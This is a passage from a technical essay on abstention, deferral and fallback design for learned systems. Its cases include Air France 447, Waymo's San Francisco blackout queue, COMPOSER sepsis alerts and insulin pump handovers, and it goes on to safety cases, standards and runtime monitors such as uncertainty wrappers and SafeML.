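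Asking also has a downside. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the rule that consulting an expert on a forecast is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. For the insulin pump, suppose again that a wrong dose does 50 units of harm, and that asking the wearer a question counts as 2 units of harm by day and 10 at night. The numbers in the table are all illustrative.

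| Situation | Model's chance of error | Wearer's chance of error | Harm avoided | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose rising at lunchtime, no meal entered | 30% | 10% | 10 | 2 | yes |
| Erratic readings at 3 a.m. | 30% | 25% | 2.5 | 10 | no |
| Steady readings on an evening when the wearer often exercises | 12% | 4% | 4 | 2 | yes |

A monitor that prompted the wearer for a decision whenever the model's chance of error exceeded 20% would wake them at 3 a.m. for little benefit and would not prompt them before the exercise. The wearer makes better decisions than the pump that evening because the pump has no information about their plans.

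*A Query Is Not a Commitment* also describes what a system can learn while in use. A system that observes every outcome can always check its own predictions, but it can check the expert's answers only when it requests them. If it stops asking after a few poor answers, it may never detect that the expert has improved.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, object that most such methods treat each decision separately. Their method learns a model of how the patient's state changes and compares the value of deferring now with that of deferring at the next step. Suppose the pump's forecast at 11 p.m. is good enough for the next dose, but there is a 40% chance that the pump will need help at 3 a.m. (illustrative figures again). Asking at bedtime has a loss of 2 units, while waiting has an average loss of 0.4 × 10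 = 4, so the pump should ask now. In the afternoon, waiting can be better. If the next reading has an 80% chance of settling the doubt, and a five-minute delay does 1 unit of harm if it does not, waiting has an average loss of 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, compared with 2 for asking immediately.

All of these methods need an estimate of how well the person performs, which normally comes from their ordinary work. With deferral, the person receives mostly hard cases, perhaps at short notice and several at a time, so their past accuracy may be a poor predictor of how they will do.

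### Air France 447

Air France 447 is the best-known case in which the automation was right to give up control but the pilots' takeover failed. The facts here come from the BEA's 2012 final report.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected that the readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, so two copilots were in charge.

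| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A copilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:46 | A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1:05 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, near 38,000 feet |
| About 1:40 | The captain returns |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The crew did not apply their procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known nose angle and engine power without needing an airspeed reading. The BEA found that the copilots had not been trained to use this procedure or to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

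They also had poor information. No display clearly showed that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it showed a nose-up command. The stall warning ignored its angle-of-attack data whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so it stopped deep in the stall and started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose.

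Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before and kept control, so the handover was survivable, but it was still a poor fallback. The aircraft had been flying steadily, and holding the last nose angle and engine power for a minute would probably have carried it through the fault. A simple controller could have done that while the crew worked out what had happened.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need for when it fails. Learned controllers pose the same problem. If a controller hands over once a year, its operator gets one real chance a year to practise, and improving the model makes those chances rarer. The operator then needs practice in a simulator, including cases in which the instruments are wrong.

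### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in which drivers resumed control from an automated system. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

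A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 600 metres in 20 seconds. In a simulator study that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over.

Touching the wheel is also only the first step in regaining control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Under the timing rule for fallbacks, that whole period counts as part of the fallback's manoeuvre. If the hazard is ten seconds away, the vehicle has to slow down or stop by itself, and the driver can take over afterwards.

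### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

A query removes most of this time pressure if the machine can wait safely and somebody is free to answer. When one of Waymo's driverless taxis is unsure how to proceed, it asks a remote assistance agent and may follow or reject the advice. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

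On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

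According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), some signals were dark from noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and some stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

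According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, so the hotline, which was the backup for the overloaded queue, was overloaded too.

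Accounts of the cause differ. Early reports said the cars might have lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* repeated this after a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's filing describes only an overload of requests. More agents would help with an overload but not with a lost connection, when the car needs its own fallback.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo explained at the hearing that it had not done so immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

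The city's records support Koopman. Most of the 42 incidents the city could identify came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars without passengers still have to cross dark intersections on the way to a depot. Cars take hours to clear the streets after a service is suspended, so the operator has to decide whether to suspend it while the queue is still short.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has failed to reach a safe enough state by itself. A car that pulled over before asking a person for help could wait 20 minutes and do far less harm.

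### Operator workload

The number of operators a fleet needs, on average, is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 cars each send a request every two hours and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer. Those 250 requests an hour create 7,500 seconds of work, enough to occupy about two operators. If a blackout makes the cars send requests 20 times as often, the fleet needs about 42 operators.

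Some spare capacity is necessary because arrivals are random. Increasing the number of operators from 42 to 50 cuts the average wait from nearly a minute and a half to less than one second, according to a standard queueing formula.

With too few operators, the queue grows until most of the fleet is waiting. It then levels off because waiting cars don't send new requests. The table shows where this happens if each of the 500 cars requests help after every six minutes of driving and stops until it gets an answer.

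| Operators | Answers per hour | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 24 | 476 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 1,200 | 120 | 380 | 19 minutes |
| 20 | 2,400 | 240 | 260 | 6.5 minutes |
| 30 | 3,600 | 360 | 140 | 2.3 minutes |

Even with ten operators, five times as many as an ordinary day requires, three quarters of the cars are still stopped in the blackout. A blackout, flood or earthquake affects all the cars together, whereas the usual argument for sharing operators depends on cars needing help at different times. Staffing based on average demand therefore fails on the days when help matters most. Smith adds that answering requests in the wrong order can make the delays worse. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, and helping a car at the back of a jam first does not free any of them.

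Reducing the number of requests can help more than hiring operators. If the cars have information about the blackout and request help only four times as often as usual, the load in the example is 8.3 operators, which the ten can handle. Waymo says in its filing that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. But the cars will also cross more dark intersections without asking for help, and the company's evidence that this is safe is mainly the number they have already crossed.

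Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Such a rise should be easy to detect. The 500 cars normally send about 42 requests in ten minutes, and a count above 70 would be very unusual. At 20 times the normal rate, they would send 70 in under a minute.

The remaining changes are harder to judge. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told the city it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. A summary of the same hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, also mentions a triage system for operational problems, and notes that the company would not tell supervisors how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces state rules that require companies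 to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. That limit applies to the hotline, not to questions the cars send.

The problem has come back in other forms. In July 2026 the city's mayor asked the state for stricter rules after robotaxis stalled among the crowds at the Fourth of July fireworks, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when cars stopped on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Telling the cars about blackouts addresses only one known cause of a surge. To handle causes that nobody has listed, the cars would probably need to be able to get out of the way without asking for help.

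### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

Withholding a prediction adds no cases to a review queue, but it may also have no effect. After the tests on stored records, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER in December 2022, and Aaron Boussina and colleagues reported the results in 2024. When the model classified a patient as high risk, the patient's nurse received an alert.

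The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, from about 23 months before COMPOSER was introduced and five months after. The researchers used the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER, and compared this with the actual outcomes. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments was 5 points higher than expected.

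The rise in prompt treatment could plausibly explain the fall in deaths, but a before-and-after study cannot separate the model's effect from other changes over the same period. The earlier period included severe waves of Covid-19, and a newly launched alert makes staff think about sepsis even when it does not sound. The alerts may also have changed which patients were recognised as having sepsis. Suppose 11 of 100 patients with recognised sepsis would have died, and alerts lead doctors to find 20 more patients with milder sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 11% to 10% (12 of 120), even though the alerts have saved nobody. Five months is also short, and the low end of the interval is only three deaths avoided per 1,000 patients.

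A randomised trial could deal with most of these problems, for example by introducing the alerts in different hospitals in random order. In 2025 several of the same researchers described a successor, COMPOSER-LLM, and tested it prospectively, but they measured the accuracy of its alarms, not patient survival. When a patient's risk score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it before the system leaves the question to staff.

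### What to do with "indeterminate"

The San Diego result concerns COMPOSER's alerts as a whole, so it does not show whether the "indeterminate" label helped or what a clinician should do when it appears.

On average, COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label indicates a lower chance of sepsis, so it would be a mistake to read it as a warning. In tests by Shashikumar and colleagues, the label appeared in roughly 8% of the hours before sepsis and 20% of other hours. If a patient's estimated chance of sepsis were 5%, the label would lower the estimate to about 2%. Treating every label as an alarm would also be impractical, because at COMPOSER's rejection rate in intensive care, a 20-bed unit would have about five "indeterminate" patients at any time.

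But treating the label as a low score defeats its purpose. A patient may get the label because nobody has ordered the blood tests that would reveal the illness. A low score could then give staff false confidence, which Shashikumar and colleagues argue the label may prevent.

They suggest dividing the label by cause. COMPOSER could separate patients with many missing measurements from those with complete but unusual records, and high rejected scores from low ones. A nurse would know what to do next after reading "Blood count missing for 14 hours", but not after reading "indeterminate". An unusual record with a high score might justify a doctor's visit. Shashikumar and colleagues also propose tracking the rejection rate every week or month, so that engineers check the model after a sudden rise. That use seems sound whatever clinicians do with the individual labels. Each of the more specific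 messages would still be another interruption, so a trial would have to show that they change care.

### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

Hybrid insulin pumps have handed control back to ordinary users for years. When the MiniMed 670G leaves automatic mode, it returns to preset background rates, and the wearer has to switch it back. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020) counted how often the pump left automatic mode in 30 children and adolescents in Qatar who had not used a pump before.

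| Reason for leaving automatic mode | Times a week, first two weeks | Times a week, third month |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sensor calibration | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| High glucose | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Insulin delivery at its maximum | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| All reasons | 8.4 | 4.2 |

The three listed reasons account for the whole improvement, because exits for other reasons stayed at 1.2 a week in both periods. Calibration means entering a finger-stick reading, so the most common cause of a handover was a task the wearer had missed rather than a problem the algorithm had found. Part of the decline probably came from what the families learned, but the clinic also adjusted the pumps' meal settings, and the study had no control group.

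In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* (2020), the same team reports that all 30 children were still using automatic mode after a year, for about 86% of the time and with 4.7 exits a week. The team compares this with a study by Lal and colleagues, in which 46% of users stopped within a year, and one by Godwin and colleagues, in which 19% had stopped after eight months. The Qatari families had volunteered, had insurance or could pay for the system themselves, and received ten hours of training and frequent follow-up, so a typical clinic should expect more people to stop.

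The imaginary pump's wearer was willing to accept four alarms a day, but these figures cast doubt on whether that would last. Four a day is 28 a week, several times the number of exits these children had, and at other clinics many users of the children's pump gave up on its automatic mode. The comparison is rough, because an exit is more disruptive than an alarm and users had other work to do for the pump. Still, a designer should measure tolerance by how many people are using the system a year later, not by what they say at the start they would accept.

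Newer insulin pumps hand control to the wearer less often. Medtronic's successor to the 670G, the MiniMed 780G, gives correction doses automatically, and with the company's later sensors it no longer requires routine finger-stick calibration. If Insulet's Omnipod 5 receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited automatic mode that delivers the lower of its own recent background rate and the wearer's preset rate. It resumes normal automatic dosing when the readings return, so the wearer need not do anything about a short gap.

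Dropping calibration removed the most common reason for exits in the Qatari study, but it also removed a regular independent check of the sensor. The first finger-stick reading would have revealed a sensor that read 50 mg/dL too low from the start. Interrupting people several times a day for calibration is too much, but one check when each new sensor starts would catch this fault with little effort.

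### Alerts within an attention budget

Power-grid researchers have built the operator's limited attention into the scoring of a competition. In Learning to Run a Power Network, which the French grid operator RTE organises with partners, software agents try to keep a simulated grid from blacking out. For the 2021 edition, Antoine Marot and colleagues added the task of sending the operator an alarm when the agents estimated that their own actions might not be enough. Each alarm used up part of a slowly refilling attention budget. An alarm earned points only if it came at a useful time before a failure and named the right area of the grid.

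This kind of budget affects when the agent should send an alarm. Suppose a correct alarm earns 10 points and the agent can send only one before the budget refills (illustrative figures). If the current chance of failure is 20%, an alarm now would earn 2 points on average. If there is also a 50% chance that a more dangerous situation will arise before the refill, with a 60% chance of failure, saving the alarm is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 points, so the agent should stay silent. If the budget were full and the next refill would otherwise be wasted, the agent should send the alarm.

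A later edition, in 2023, asked agents to warn the operator about power lines whose loss they could not handle, and it penalised both needless alerts and missing ones. The penalties imply a threshold, as in the cost rule. With illustrative scores of +2 for a blackout that the agent warned about, −10 for one that it did not, −1 for a needless alert and +1 for correct silence, an alert is worthwhile when

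2*p* − (1 − *p*) > −10*p* + (1 − *p*)

which holds when *p*, the chance of a blackout, exceeds 1 in 7.

Penalties suit a real control room better than a fixed budget, which can block alarms just when faults are most common, as the pump's abstention budget can. A high penalty for each additional alarm still discourages trivial ones but lets the agent interrupt the operator when a blackout is likely.

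## Making the safety case for the fallback

Before a regulator or hospital approves a system that abstains, its designers have to show in a safety case that the fallback, the monitor and the handover work together. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

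*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers build a safety case. They start from the hazards of the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to them, set safety requirements for each component and collect evidence that it meets them. The argument applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the engineers designed the system. For the insulin pump, the ODD might be non-pregnant adults who wear a particular type of sensor.

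For a system that abstains, the designers have six claims to support.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The fallback is safe from every state in which it can be triggered | A proof that a recovery set exists, and tests that start the fallback in the worst states the monitor allows |
| The monitor catches failures at a stated rate | Independent failure trials that played no part in setting the threshold |
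| The switch is fast enough | Near-worst-case delays, measured on the real machine |
| The model, monitor and fallback do not fail from one cause | Separate sensors and software, and tests for correlated errors |
| Needless fallbacks are rare and tolerable | False alarms counted in a silent run, and the harm that each one does |
| The evidence still holds in the place of use | Local test data, and continued checks after the system enters service |

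### Common gaps in the evidence

Designers often assume that the fallback is safe, as Sinha and colleagues observed of earlier work. Engineers who do test it tend to start from a stable state. The pump's preset rate may pass every test that begins at a steady 120 mg/dL and still be dangerous just after a large wrong dose.

When the evidence for a monitor falls short, it is usually because it measures the wrong thing. Hodge and colleagues found papers that judge safety by how accurately a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, rather than by whether it catches the model's failures. They add that a system that works 99% of the time can still be unsafe, because failures in the remaining 1% can cause serious hazards. Evidence about the speed of the switch to the fallback is often weak because it consists of average or simulated delays.

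The most common gap in the case for independence is a backup that copies the original, as in the 2023 UK air traffic failure. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, advises designers who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. As an illustration, suppose two monitors each miss 5% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% of failures. If a shared cause, such as a common sensor, makes both miss the same 2% of failures and their other misses are independent, both miss about 2.1%, more than eight times as many.

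Designers tend to report how often false alarms occur but not what each one does to the machine or patient. The hardest figure to obtain for the place of use is how often conditions will differ from those in the design, which Hodge and colleagues list as an open challenge. They also use the example of a car designed to read European traffic signs to show why checking the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) is not enough. The car could misread a Chinese sign, which is outside the ODD, a rare European sign that appears in too few training images, or a sign that is in the training data but that the network failed to learn. A monitor that checks only location and weather could prevent the first error by detecting that the car has left Europe, but it would miss the other two.

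### Adding up the risk

Some of these claims include numbers that designers can combine to estimate how often the system does harm. As an illustration, suppose that 0.001 times an hour, or about nine times a year, the pump receives a dangerous input, meaning one that would make the model give a wrong dose. The monitor misses 5% of these inputs, and half of the misses do harm. When the monitor catches one, the fallback fails 1% of the time, and each such failure does harm.

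- missed inputs: 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 harmful events per 100,000 hours
- failed fallbacks: 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95 harmful events per 100,000 hours

The total is about 3.5 per 100,000 hours, or about one harmful event every three years for someone who always wears the pump. If engineers cut the misses tenfold, to 0.5%, the total falls to about 1.2, and the fallback causes 80% of it. Cutting the misses tenfold again would only lower the total to about 1.0, while halving the fallback's failure rate instead would lower it to about 0.7.

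This estimate still leaves out false alarms. Suppose there is one every 100 hours and one in 1,000 does harm, which adds 1 harmful event per 100,000 hours. This failure rate is lower than the 1% above because a false alarm usually occurs when the sensor works and glucose is normal. The table also shows the case where the engineers reduce misses just by lowering the threshold, which makes false alarms five times as common.

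| Design | Missed inputs | Failed fallbacks | False alarms | Total per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Original monitor | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 4.45 |
| Better monitor, a tenth of the misses | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Original monitor, lower threshold | 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 6.25 |

The lower threshold makes the pump more dangerous, although the monitor catches 99.5% of dangerous inputs.

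Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is the rate of dangerous inputs. The harm from misses and failed fallbacks is proportional to this rate, so a bad batch of sensors that makes dangerous inputs ten times as common raises that harm tenfold. The second is that the fallback's 1% failure rate applies to the inputs that the monitor catches. If a tenth of those inputs come from a fault that also disables the fallback, failed fallbacks cause at least 9.5 harmful events per 100,000 hours instead of 0.95.

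### How much a test can show

The miss rate in this calculation has to come from trials, and a small number of trials without a miss is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent failure trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%. A monitor that misses 1% or more of failures would therefore pass such a test less than 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any large *n*, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after no misses is about 3 ÷ *n*.

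| Miss rate to support | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the monitor has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. Engineers should plan for more trials and decide in advance how many misses they will accept. Repeating the test until it produces a perfect result would invalidate the 95% confidence.

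Conformal calibration needs only about 100 recorded failures for the same 1% limit, but it guarantees that limit on average over possible calibration sets, whereas the 300 trials test the specific monitor that will go into the pump. The trials must use new failures, because the threshold already fits the failures used to set it.

The result also covers only the kinds of failure that the engineers tried, in the proportions they tried them. If they divided the 300 trials equally between detached sensors, lost signals and slow drift, the 100 trials of each kind support only a miss rate below about 3% for that kind. If 5% of real failures are of a kind nobody tried, such as sensors that read too low from the start, and the monitor misses them all, the overall miss rate could be almost 6%, even though the test supported 1%.

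Engineers could instead measure the harm rate of the whole system. To support a rate below 3.5 per 100,000 hours, they would need about 87,000 hours without a harmful event. A hundred wearers could reach that total in five weeks, but they would be relying on a pump that nobody had yet shown to be safe. Direct testing is infeasible in aviation, where a failure with catastrophic effects on a large aeroplane should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure would take three billion hours without such a failure. Safety cases therefore break the risk into parts that engineers can test separately. Multiplying the failure rates of those parts gives the correct overall rate only if each one applies to the cases that the previous part passes on.

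### Standards and guidance in 2026

Several documents, mostly for vehicles and aircraft, set out what a safety case for the fallback should contain. None gives a miss rate that would be acceptable for every system.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448 is directly relevant to unfamiliar inputs because it requires engineers to identify the conditions that trigger such errors and to reduce the risk from both known and unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the data, the assurance argument and monitoring in operation.

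*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5, in which the system does the driving, and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083. UL 4600 requires a safety case for autonomous products. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout. The latest edition listed by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec in June 2026 is the third, from March 2023. The standard's scope text describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of hazards and other topics.

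AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives more detailed instructions for the learned component. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the argument. Paterson and Habli, who helped write AMLAS, also wrote the review with Hodge, which shows where anomaly detection fits into a similar process. During data management, detection can reveal gaps in the training set. During verification, it can show where the ODD is too broad for the model. After deployment, an alarm can lead engineers to retrain the model, which means they must also update the detector and the safety case. AMLAS is not specific to one industry, so the pump's designers could use it.

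EASA's guidance is the most explicit about monitors and fallbacks. The 2024 concept paper, known as Issue 02, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. Among other things, applicants should:

- write requirements for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and for monitoring the ODD and the model's performance
- estimate failure probabilities conservatively, with a margin for how much worse the model may do on new data
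- identify parts of the ODD where errors are unusually large
- record data in service, and set thresholds and review periods to check that the design assumptions still hold

EASA acknowledges that it is hard to turn a learned model's performance into a probability for a safety analysis, and that the usual error estimates are averages. The third item is important because an average can hide a region where the model fails often.

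Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, interpret EASA's guidance as requiring proof that test data cover the whole ODD without critical gaps. This is difficult because there are so many combinations of conditions. Ten conditions, such as altitude, light and rain, with five ranges each, give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Testing each one for a minute would take more than 18 years. Torens and Gupta (2025) describe a complementary check that monitors environmental conditions during operation and compares them with the training distribution. An operator can also shrink the ODD, for example by flying only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., but this makes the aircraft less useful.

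These rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March, that EASA had not published its responses by September, and that a second proposal will contain requirements for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. If nobody is present, the fallback cannot be to hand over to a pilot. EASA (2026) also told Asia-Pacific regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without a realistic role, training, alerts and a way to recover.

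### Uncertainty wrappers

A safety case based on past tests also needs evidence gathered while the system runs. Uncertainty wrappers, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, attach an error probability to each prediction without using the model's internals. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper gives an upper bound on this probability, at a chosen confidence level, rather than a best guess.

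The wrapper uses a decision tree to sort inputs into groups by conditions that affect quality. For a camera, these might be rain, darkness or a dirty lens; for the pump, the sensor's age and recent gaps in the signal. Engineers then count the model's errors in each group on separate calibration data and calculate the bound. A second part of the wrapper checks whether the input is within the model's intended scope.

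Suppose the model gave wrong doses in 5 of 1,000 calibration cases from one group and 1 of 200 from another (illustrative figures). The observed error rate is 0.5% in both, but at 99.9% confidence the upper bound is about 1.6% for the larger group and 4.5% for the smaller one, because the smaller group provides less evidence. If the pump should abstain at night when this upper bound exceeds 4%, it would let the model act on inputs from the larger group and abstain on those from the smaller one.

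Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the method to repeated observations, in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They tested it on a network that classifies German traffic signs as a car approaches, using real images with simulated rain, dirt, blur and other defects. The network misclassified 7.9% of single images. Taking a majority vote over all the images seen so far lowered the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

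The wrapper then had to estimate the uncertainty of the vote. One simple method multiplies the error probabilities of the separate images, so three images with a 10% chance of error each would give 0.1%. This was badly overconfident because a dirty lens or fog affects every image in the series. Taking the highest single probability was safe but far too cautious. The new wrapper used features of the series, such as the share of images whose individual predictions matched the vote. It assigned 65.9% of cases its lowest bound on the error probability, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, and its estimates showed no measurable overconfidence on the test data.

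These results are promising, but the 99.9% confidence level depends on the cases being independent. A group needs at least 956 independent cases without an error to reach a bound of 0.72%, and the calibration data came from only 392 image series. Groß and colleagues reused each series 28 times with different simulated conditions and took ten images from each version. Images of the same sign are related, so a standard calculation that treats them as independent would make the bound too low. Groß and colleagues also kept all the data within the intended scope and left out the part of the wrapper that checks scope. The experiment therefore supports using the wrapper for poor-quality inputs, but it did not test the wrapper on out-of-distribution inputs.

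*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that uses lasers to measure individual cells. In any application, the calibration data must represent the setting where engineers use the method.

### SafeML

SafeML checks whether that condition still holds by comparing a batch of recent inputs with the training data. For each variable, it measures the distance between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each level. One measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between them. If 50% of the pump's training readings were below 130 mg/dL but only 30% of recent ones are, and no other level has a larger gap, the distance is 0.2.

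*Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that SafeML does not determine what distance is too large, and proposes a systematic way to choose that threshold. It uses power analysis to calculate how many samples the comparison needs. With *n* independent readings and a very large training set, chance produces a distance above about 1.36 ÷ √*n* only 5% of the time. For a day of 288 readings the limit is 0.08, so a distance of 0.2 is clear evidence of a shift. For an hour of 12 readings the limit is 0.39, so a distance of 0.2 could easily occur by chance. Successive glucose readings are not independent, so in practice the pump would need even more readings.

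SafeML is therefore too slow to stop a single wrong dose. It is better suited to showing that the conditions behind the safety case no longer apply. It can also miss a harmful change, such as an infection, that doesn't alter the distribution of inputs. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), SafeML has been extended to time series and is cited in the German specification DIN SPEC 92005, but setting the threshold remains difficult.

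*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) connects SafeML to a fallback for automated vehicles driving in a convoy. It combines SafeML's statistical distance with other evidence, such as speed and spacing, in a Bayesian network to calculate the probability of danger. The convoy switched to a more conservative mode when the inputs looked unfamiliar, even if its speed and spacing were normal. SafeML still missed some dangerous cases, and a safety case would have to include the rate of these misses in the risk calculation.

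### Does a monitor make an unproven model acceptable?

Engineers disagree about how much a monitor can contribute to a safety case. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a learned model cannot reach the required statistical guarantee on its own, even after thorough verification, but potentially can with a run-time monitor.

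The risk arithmetic partly supports this view. Without a monitor, the pump's model would cause 50 harmful events per 100,000 hours. To reach 3.5 on its own, the model would have to become about 14 times safer, and engineers would then need 87,000 hours without a harmful event to show it. With a monitor, they can keep the model and support the same figure with 59 failure trials in which the monitor misses none, 299 fallback trials without a failure, and a few thousand hours of records that show how often dangerous inputs occur.

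The objection is that the safety case now depends on showing that the monitor works. A conventional monitor checks a written rule, such as a minimum distance from a wall. Nobody can write a complete rule for when a network trained on examples is safe, so its monitor must also learn to predict this from examples, and may fail for the same reasons. The 59 trials are evidence that the monitor works only if the failures in them resemble the ones that will occur in use, and no number of trials can establish that.

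In its 2024 guidance, EASA accepts output monitoring with a traditional backup as a way to reduce the risk that remains when designers cannot fully explain a model or verify its training. But it does not let the monitor make up for gaps in the safety assessment. That assessment also covers the monitor and backup, including any need for them to be independent of the model.

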